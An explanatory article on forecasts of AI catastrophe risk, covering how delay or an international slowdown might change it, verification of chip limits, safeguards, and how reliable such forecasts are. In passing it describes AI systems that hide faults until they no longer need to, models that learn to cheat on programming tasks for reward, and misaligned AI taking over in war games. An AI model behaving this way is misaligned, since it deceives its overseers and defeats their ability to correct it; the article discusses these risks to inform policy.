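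The correlation could also be zero when every respondent believes that a ten-year delay would halve the risk. This would happen if the most worried people expected AGI at the same time as everyone else. One person's estimates need not follow the pattern between people. In 2022 Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2050, much later than the summit's, yet his overall estimate of the risk was twice as high. His risk estimates for particular arrival dates still fell with each later date. To learn what safety leaders think delay would do, the organisers would have had to ask each of them to estimate the risk for several arrival dates, as Lifland did.

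Most of the leaders (73%) also wanted the field to direct more resources to preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Extra years for alignment research might do little to prevent that. The leaders leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI, although those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. When they chose up to three kinds of work that most needed additional money, advocacy and policy were near the top, and technical safety research came tenth out of 14.

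One critic objected that the organisers had chosen people who largely agreed with one another, given them essays by central figures in the same circle, and then presented their survey answers as what leaders in AI safety think. He thought the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. The organisers accepted that an event on existential risk selects for certain beliefs. They replied, however, that attendees' votes had soon determined which essays were most prominent, that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the essays, and that the answers varied widely.

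Another critic named groups that he thought the summit's main circle did not cover, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of them were decently represented. Adding the missing people could move the median either way, because MIRI's staff usually estimate a higher risk than the summit's median of 25% and academics usually estimate a lower one.

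The choice of guests could also make the correlation between early dates and high risk look weaker at the summit than it is among AI researchers in general. People are more likely to work on AI safety if they think AI is very dangerous or expect it very soon. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 and sees little danger is unlikely to attend, so the guests who expect AGI late will tend to be those who think the risk is high.

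## Whether deliberate slowing would lower the risk

Forecasts by arrival date don't show what would happen if governments or companies chose to slow AI down, and few people have estimated the effect. Those few generally expect a slowdown to reduce the risk, provided that the leading countries join it and can check on each other. Critics reply that a slowdown could give the lead to someone less careful, or collapse after a few years and leave the world in more danger than before.

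### A policy workshop in 2023

In spring 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had recently called for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI work, held a two-day workshop on policies for reducing AI risk. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists in AI and AI policy took part, but on average only five or six answered each question. Metaculus warned readers not to treat the median forecasts as fully authoritative.

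One proposal was to cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Participants gave a 51% chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 without such a cap, and a 68% chance with one. Some reasoned that a cap would stop the top companies from pulling further ahead by using more computing power. Having more developers at the forefront could intensify competition, but the participants who studied the question agreed that the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh the harm from this.

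They did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe with and without the cap, so their judgment does not show how much risk it would remove. The workshop did produce such estimates for an intermediate danger. The first AI agents were language models inside extra software that let them act on their own, and participants gave a 90% chance that such agents would repeatedly improve that software themselves. They put the chance at 67% if rules prevented models from calling themselves through the interfaces that outside programs use, and at 60% if the United States also banned the open release of the most powerful models. Participants were more optimistic about these two policies than about any others.

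They also expected governments to do little. They gave a 15% chance of limits on computing power by 2027, and a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring both to be open about large training runs. They thought American limits by 2025 were more likely if AI had caused a "moderate catastrophe" by then (30%) than if it had not (10%). To count as a moderate catastrophe, an event only had to prompt a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

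Some of the deadlines have passed. The United States adopted no cap on training by 2025, as most participants had expected. They had given a 15% chance that developers would have to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reports in October 2023, five months after Metaculus published the forecasts, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Participants gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4, then the leading model, by 2027, and this happened well before the deadline. The treaty forecast remains open until 2030.

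### Risk with and without an international slowdown

More recent estimates come from the *AI 2040* team. In their scenario, an American president has to choose between five plans in the late 2020s. Kokotajlo described the plans in his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

| Plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| D | Companies race to automate AI research as fast as they can |
| C | The United States adds safety rules, but only as many as it can afford while staying ahead of China, which allows a delay of a few months at most |
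| B | As in Plan C, but the United States also tries to hold back Chinese AI, perhaps by sabotage |
| A | The United States and China slow down together and verify each other's compliance, so superintelligence arrives in about 2040 |
| S | Governments shut down advanced AI development |

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% risk of total catastrophe assumes that such a plan happens. His overall estimate is much higher. Hamamoto (2026), writing about another interview from that month, reports that Kokotajlo gave a 70% chance of a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, though not necessarily one that causes extinction.

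If Kokotajlo's 15% estimate of the risk with Plan A and his 70% estimate of the overall risk refer to roughly the same outcome, the risk without the plan can be calculated from them. It would be about 73% if the plan has a 5% chance of happening, and about 84% if it has a 20% chance. His estimate would therefore be about 58 to 69 percentage points lower with the plan than without it.

That difference is far larger than any survey has found, and there are good reasons not to attribute all of it to delay. Under Plan A, companies also publish how they train their systems, several countries reach similar capabilities, and AI systems from different companies monitor one another. A ten-year delay without these measures might achieve much less. A world in which Washington and Beijing can agree on such a plan is also probably safer to begin with. Kokotajlo helped design the plan, so he may be too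 optimistic about how well it would work.

His team has also tested the idea in about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most started a few months before AI automated AI research, and these often ended with AI systems that could easily take over if they were misaligned. About ten started with the United States and China agreeing in principle to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average.

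Some of those ten games still ended badly. In roughly two of them, the players restricted computing power without opening up the research. Few people could work with the AI systems, so alignment research made little progress over several years. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator.

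The games are useful mainly as evidence of how governments might waste the time a slowdown gives them. They can't show how hard alignment is, because the person playing the AI decides whether it is aligned.

### Less careful rivals

Fear of losing the race limits Plan C to a few months. If American rules delay developers by more than that, a Chinese developer takes the lead, and it may be no more careful. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes Plan A as an arms-control deal in which both countries accept the same limits, so neither has to worry that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

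Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. China would catch up slightly, but its leaders would have more reason to believe the United States was serious.

A joint slowdown also needs a way to detect cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, reports that most AI chips sit in data centres too large to hide easily, and that sales records can help inspectors trace the rest. The plan's team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using all of the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

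That estimate could easily be wrong. But anyone who thinks a secret project could do it in two years should worry even more about having no slowdown, because companies working openly would have about 65 times as many chips and, Kokotajlo says, would probably need only a few months.

A better algorithm could make dangerous AI possible with fewer chips. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, one reader argued that researchers would probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on data centres would then achieve little, so he wanted governments to restrict research publication as well. Another reader thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power.

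One of the scenario's authors was open to stricter rules but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy might also fail to protect the agreement, because if both governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. How long a deal can last therefore depends partly on when someone discovers such an algorithm, which nobody can plan.

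### A stockpile of chips

Plan A allows countries to keep building data centres while they hold back the most dangerous research. If the agreement collapsed, companies would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times the computing power they had when the agreement began. Tom Davidson, a critic of this part of the plan, calls the stockpile "dry tinder". An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year might then take days. The objection is most serious for people who think a shortage of chips would otherwise have kept the last stage of AI progress gradual, because the delay would remove that shortage.

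The plan addresses this by making the new data centres easy to destroy. Each country could hold a remote switch that disables the other's chips. Alternatively, the United States could build its new centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada, so that either could seize its rival's centres without attacking its rival's territory.

Governments might not go through with destroying a rival's chips, because they would expect to lose their own chips and a large part of their economy. Kokotajlo accepts that leaders might hold back, but thinks they would do so only if the danger looked fairly small. Even if the slowdown collapsed, he expects the world to be no worse off than if it had never slowed down, because researchers would have learned a great deal in the meantime.

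His reply assumes that governments can tell how dangerous a new system is. But he also says that the plan's most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous system because they wrongly believe it is safe, especially in the first few years. In that case, nobody would destroy the chips.

Davidson would reverse the plan by restricting new data centres and letting algorithms improve. If that deal collapsed, companies would first have to build the centres, which takes a long time. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but has doubts, mainly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and the safest designs may need ten times as much computing power as the most efficient ones. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement was more enthusiastic and thought heavy limits on chips alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

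### What researchers could do with the time

A slowdown that starts too early could leave safety researchers studying systems too weak for them to learn much from. Plan A tries to avoid this by choosing the capability level at which to stop. In its scenario, AI development halts for about six months in 2029 while governments set up inspections, then continues cautiously. It halts again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts. Plan A argues that people could still control systems at that level by monitoring them closely, and could put huge numbers of them to work on alignment.

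Kokotajlo thinks ten years of research by humans alone would probably not be enough to solve alignment. If people first built honest AI researchers at the level of human experts, he thinks a very large number of them might solve it in a few years. He therefore sees most of the value of delay in reaching that stage safely and staying there. He considers three months far too short, because a misaligned system might hide its faults until it no longer needed to.

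He also gave a more ordinary example of how companies could use extra time. They train AI systems on large collections of programming tasks, and a system can earn a reward on some of these tasks only by cheating, so training may teach it to cheat. Companies already look for such tasks and remove them, but this is not their highest priority in a race.

According to Kokotajlo, people at MIRI expect the plan to fail before the helpful AI researchers exist, because they think decision-makers would approve systems that only seem aligned, and those systems would then do the safety research. Someone who agrees has a reason to prefer Plan S, which stops development earlier. Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he came to believe that countries could keep such an agreement for decades.

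### How long a slowdown could last

Past arms agreements have a mixed record. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but Russia's war in Ukraine led to the suspension of the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make it easier every year to cheat on an AI slowdown, until a computer of the size a university might own could train a dangerous system. He concludes that any slowdown should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

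Other dangers, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would continue during the delay. Alexander argues that as the delay lengthens, these dangers matter more relative to the remaining risk from AI, until further delay does more harm than good. He expects this to take decades.

The 2026 expert panel's forecasts imply a risk of about 5% by 2100 from catastrophes unrelated to AI, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year if the risk is spread evenly. Even if advanced AI would end all these dangers on arrival, a ten-year delay would add about 0.7 percentage points of risk. The panel's median forecast for an AI-related catastrophe under rapid progress was 10%, so by this rough measure the delay would be worthwhile if it removed more than about a fourteenth of that risk. The comparison leaves out people who would die of diseases that AI might have cured, and it covers only disasters that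 kill more than a tenth of humanity.

### Whether safeguards can do the work of delay

Slowing AI progress might be unnecessary if specific protections could remove most of the danger while AI kept improving. The best evidence for this concerns biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

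*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. With safeguards, including protections on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell almost back to 0.3%. The experts therefore thought society could keep the more capable AI and avoid nearly all of the added risk.

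*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reached a similar estimate by a different method. It considers a world in which AI helps many more science graduates make viruses as complex as influenza and plan attacks. The annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean 12,000 extra deaths a year on average. Protective measures could also reduce this risk significantly. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave similar median estimates, though all were very uncertain.

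These studies concern disasters far smaller than the catastrophes in most of the forecasts above. A catastrophe that kills 800 million people is 8,000 times deadlier than an epidemic that kills 100,000. Defenders also have many chances to stop a biological attack, because the attacker needs materials, equipment and skill as well as advice. They may have no such chances against a misaligned AI system that hides its intentions.

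Researchers can also test some of the claims about biological risk. The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's answers. Nobody can run a similar trial of whether a superintelligence would obey its makers, so people are less likely to settle their disagreements about that danger before it arrives.

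Experts in a study of a wider range of dangers expected safeguards to help but leave serious risks. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year horizon. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable harm. Without further action, the experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause such an outcome. With reasonable and cost-effective protections, they judged five to be above that threshold.

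Thirteen risks dropped to 10% or below, but that count doesn't show how much safer the experts thought the world would be, because it would include a risk that fell from 11% to 9% but not one that fell from 40% to 12%. The researchers also warn against adding the risks together, because many overlap. And the study compared protections with no further action, so it can't show whether adding a slowdown would have brought the remaining five below 10%.

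Competition between developers was among the five expected sources of the most severe harm. This makes it harder to rely on safeguards alone, since a company in a race has less reason to adopt a protection that slows it down. Kokotajlo compares safety to the seat belts and airbags that make a car more expensive. An aligned system may need slower training or a less efficient design, in which case the safeguard would itself slow development.

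### Whether governments would act

Governments may be more willing to hold back individual products than to slow the whole field. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

Panellists who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had already chosen to withhold its Mythos model, and took this as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in. They also pointed to new powers under the European Union's AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction thought that voluntary restraint by companies would make government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after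 its release.

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals. The order did not settle the forecast because the company had already released both models. But it shows that a government can act quickly against a leading developer, so the 25% chance of a restriction by 2028 looks low in hindsight.

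However, restricting release would not necessarily slow AI progress. The developer could keep training the system and use it privately to build the next one. The restriction would keep a dangerous tool away from criminals but do little about the risk that worries Kokotajlo most, which comes from AI systems that automate research inside the companies.

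## How far these judgments can be trusted

Nobody will be able to check a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 for a long time, and risk estimates for speeds of progress that never occur can never be tested. However, many shorter-range forecasts about AI can now be checked, and they show how well similar people anticipated the technology. There is also good evidence on how much a question's wording changes the answers.

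### The tournament's short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary of that paper, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

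| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
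| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but on average they still gave these results only about a one in four chance. All four results depended on the rapid improvement of language models, so underestimating them was closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. General scepticism about new technology evidently doesn't explain the mistake, because both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

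Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat the simple methods of assuming nothing would change or extending the current trend. These methods suited many of the questions because those questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it did not beat trend extension either. This is a reason to trust a group's median more than any one member's estimate, even if that member is well known.

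The institute also checked whether more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The groups' forecasting records therefore give no special support to either the superforecasters' low estimates or the experts' higher ones. In the tournament, people who were good at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower risk estimates, but those who were good at predicting events did not.

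That test covers bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may not carry over to superintelligence. On the four AI results alone, the group more worried about AI made the smaller error. This is only weak evidence for the higher risk estimates because the results are so closely related.

### Forecasts for 2025

People who expect fast progress did much better at forecasting AI in 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for that year from 421 people, mostly its own followers. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

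The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. The forecast for a set of machine-learning research problems was almost as close. The forecasters overestimated the score on a test of repairing real software, expecting 88% when the result was 81%. They underestimated AI's performance on professional cybersecurity problems, expecting 62% when it scored 82%.

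The forecasters did worse on the effects of AI outside these tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would go from "medium" to "high" in its assessment of how much its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

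A forecast of catastrophe depends heavily on effects like these, because it requires judging what people will do with a capable system and whether the public will demand protection in time. The forecasters underestimated how much AI could help someone make a weapon and overestimated how much the public would worry. Each error comes from one question about one year, but both would make someone too optimistic about society's ability to cope with rapid progress.

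The accuracy of one-year forecasts also did little to settle who is right about when AGI will arrive. Forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them earlier, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how much can be inferred from the scores.

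### The panel's forecast about mathematics

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In August and September 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was almost the same.

The first solution came about a year later. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of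 code that a computer can check. The next day, two organisations that work on such proofs, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed it, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

The panel's 20% forecast is not yet officially wrong, because the question has strict conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, must accept the solution. The Clay Institute requires that a suitable outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. The only earlier prize, for the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, came after seven years. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave a 2% chance for 2027 and 40% for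 2030, and suggested that these rules might explain why other panellists' forecasts were lower than his.

Five mathematicians would also have to agree that the AI's contribution "likely could not have been produced without the AI". They might hesitate over the Riemann hypothesis, because Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival 900-page draft proof without AI, and other mathematicians are still checking it.

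After the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters on the panel gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Williams. The Riemann proof arrived more than a month before that deadline. Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, and specialists were surprised too. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

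The panel also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. METR measures the length of the longest programming tasks that AI can reliably complete. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but it had already passed three hours when the survey closed.

Panellists have changed their views in response to such progress, but usually not by much. In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, as it had about nine months earlier. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.4.

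### What an error about speed changes

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its AI timelines in November 2026, and Sentinel, another forecasting group, also shortened its timelines that month. But someone can be badly wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous each speed would be.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 3% otherwise. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her overall estimate is 4.4%. If events persuade her that rapid progress has a 70% chance, her overall estimate almost doubles, to 7.9%, although she has not changed her mind about the danger at either speed.

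By the same reasoning, much of the disagreement over risk would have remained even if everyone had correctly predicted how fast AI would improve. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, which now looks much too low. But when superforecasters were asked to assume AGI by 2070, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was still only about 1%, compared with 6% for AI experts.

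Events since June 2026 have also made the panel's risk estimate for slow progress less useful. In the slow scenario for 2030, AI rarely solves hard research problems in new ways, but by November 2026 this was no longer true of mathematics. Overall progress could still end up closest to the slow scenario, for instance if robots and self-driving cars disappoint. But a government that slows AI now would start from more capable systems than that scenario describes, so the panel's estimate of 2% by 2100 may be too low for such a slowdown.

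Panellists who are surprised by the speed of AI progress may also have reason to change their estimates of the risk at each speed. A panellist who thought rapid progress almost impossible may have given little thought to what it would be like. Once it looks likely, she might notice dangers she had missed, or see that AI is helping with safety research more than she had expected. Mistakes about speed therefore suggest that some of the risk estimates rest on little thought, but they don't show whether those estimates are too high or too low.

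### How wording changes the numbers

The tournament's organisers also surveyed members of the public and found that their answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5%. When they answered in odds and saw different example probabilities, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Either change, or both, could have caused the difference.

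The effect on experts is probably much smaller, since they have thought about these numbers before, but it may not be zero. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the danger, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' final median was 3%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated the 10% figures in the material as the highest reasonable answer.

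AI researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the date by which machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation was about 70 years later than the date for every task. The two dates should be close, because occupations consist of tasks. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so one unusual sample does not explain it.

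The researchers were not sure what caused the gap between the answers about tasks and the answers about occupations. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to automation. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

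Even a small change in how people gave their answers had a large effect. Respondents who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for particular years put it 34 years away.

The wording of a question probably affects the level of risk people report more than how they compare slow and rapid progress. Someone who thinks in percentages might give a risk of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. If the question led her to think in odds instead, she might answer 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,000. She would rate rapid progress five times as dangerous in both cases, but the difference would fall from 8 percentage points to 0.08, so a slowdown would seem much less valuable.

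People who see a slow scenario and a rapid one side by side may assume that the questioner expects different answers. To test this, researchers could randomly split a panel in half and show each half only one scenario. If the two halves' risk estimates differed much less than estimates made side by side, the side-by-side method would be exaggerating the difference.

### Knowledge of AI safety and concern about it

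Some safety specialists think that other AI experts worry less because they don't know the arguments. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts gives this view some support. Field emailed about 1,090 people, and two-thirds of those who answered were academics. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

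People who knew AI safety concepts were more concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

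*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who already fear AI are more likely to read about AI safety, so their concern could be the cause of their familiarity rather than the result. In that case, teaching sceptics the field's vocabulary would do little to change their views.

The correlation is weak, and the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample could also account for a large part of it. Most of them came from the fellowship that funded the survey. They knew the vocabulary and strongly rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while the average academic or industry researcher leaned slightly towards agreeing with it.

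Field tested the effect of arguments directly by giving each respondent one of four readings at random. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction or AGI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The test was weak because the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past them.

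A longer presentation had a clearer effect on a different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk by Soares about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Before and after the talk, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

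This supports the idea that ignorance keeps concern low, at least for newcomers who choose to attend such a talk. But people who knew more about the subject did not arrive with higher estimates than people who knew less. The audience had come to hear an argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, so informed sceptics may have stayed away. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

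Unfamiliarity can't explain all of the disagreement, however, because weeks of exposure to the arguments barely moved the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

Field's survey also compares each person's preferred timing for AGI with their view of the danger, which the published results of the 2023 researcher survey do not. Among these experts, the two were strongly correlated. People who wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible tended to regard AI as a controllable tool, while people who wanted to wait tended to take catastrophic risks more seriously.

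### Levels of risk and the direction of the answers

Overall risk estimates differ enormously between groups. Most of the figures below are for extinction or a similar outcome, but the definitions vary, and the last row covers a much less extreme outcome over a shorter period.

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 2% |
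| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| General existential risk experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 2% |

The safety leaders' median is about 66 times the superforecasters'. Part of this gap comes from differing definitions, because humanity could lose control of its future without dying out. Another part comes from who participates. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the medians are also imprecise. Grace and colleagues cite a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the tournament's AI experts, which overlaps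 with the superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75%.

People agree much more that the risk is higher when progress is faster. The 2026 panel's median for a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. In the thread Lifland started, the median risk was about twice as high for AGI in the late 2020s as for AGI after 2060, and on Metaculus it was about three times as high. In the 2023 collaboration, both sides thought the risk would be roughly half as high if investment in AI collapsed, even though the concerned group's estimates were more than 200 times the sceptics'.

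This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the 2100 deadline affects some of these forecasts and all of them depend on what the respondents imagined would cause the delay. Many of the respondents have also read the same arguments and one another's forecasts, so they could be making the same mistake.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than the estimated level of risk, because groups that disagree about almost everything else associate slower progress with lower risk. The size of the effect is far less certain. Assuming a collapse in investment lowered the sceptics' estimate by only 0.06 percentage points, while the median in Lifland's thread was 40 points lower for the latest AI arrival dates than for the late 2020s.

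## How large the time-sensitive band must be

The time-sensitive band is the set of futures that end in catastrophe only if AI progress is fast. A forecaster's probabilities of catastrophe under fast and slow progress set limits on its size. With the 2026 expert panel's medians, the band is between 8% and 10% of all futures, which is small but makes up at least four-fifths of the risk under rapid progress. With Eli Lifland's 2022 estimates, it is between 15% and 55%. The lower limits assume that speed alone explains the difference between the two probabilities, which is probably not quite true.

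### Four groups of futures

Suppose a single forecaster sorts every possible future by what would happen at each speed.

| Group | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| *e* | Safe | Safe |
| *d* | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| *h* | Catastrophe | Safe |
| *r* | Safe | Catastrophe |

Each letter stands for the probability of its group, so the four add up to 100%. The time-sensitive band is *h*. In the *r* futures, slowing down causes the catastrophe, for instance because a careful company loses its lead to a careless one.

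Fast progress ends in catastrophe in the *d* and *h* futures, so the risk if progress is fast is *F* = *d* + *h*. Slow progress ends in catastrophe in the *d* and *r* futures, so the risk if progress is slow is *S* = *d* + *r*. Subtracting one from the other removes *d*:

*F* − *S* = *h* − *r*

Forecasters usually give only *F* and *S*, which limit *h* but don't determine it. Because *r* can't be negative, *h* is at least *F* − *S*, or at least zero if slow progress is more dangerous. Every future in the band is a catastrophe if progress is fast and safe if it is slow, so *h* can't be larger than the smaller of *F* and 1 − *S*.

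Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the same limits for questions such as whether a chemical caused a patient's illness. They prove that nobody can tighten the limits without a further assumption. Even a perfect experiment would not settle the question, because no patient can be both exposed and unexposed. One assumption that would settle it is "no prevention", which means exposure never protects anyone. For AI, the equivalent is that haste never prevents a catastrophe, in which case *r* is zero and *h* is exactly *F* − *S*.

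A government choosing between fast progress and one particular slowdown doesn't need to know *h*, because *F* − *S* is the overall change in risk. The size of the band matters more if the government can choose how to slow down. A well-designed slowdown might avoid some of the *r* futures, for example by keeping careless rivals from taking the lead, and could gain at most *h* by doing so.

### The band on the panel's medians

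The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If one person held both views, they would expect ten of 100 equally likely futures to end in catastrophe if progress is rapid, and two if it is slow. The estimates don't show whether those two futures are among the ten.

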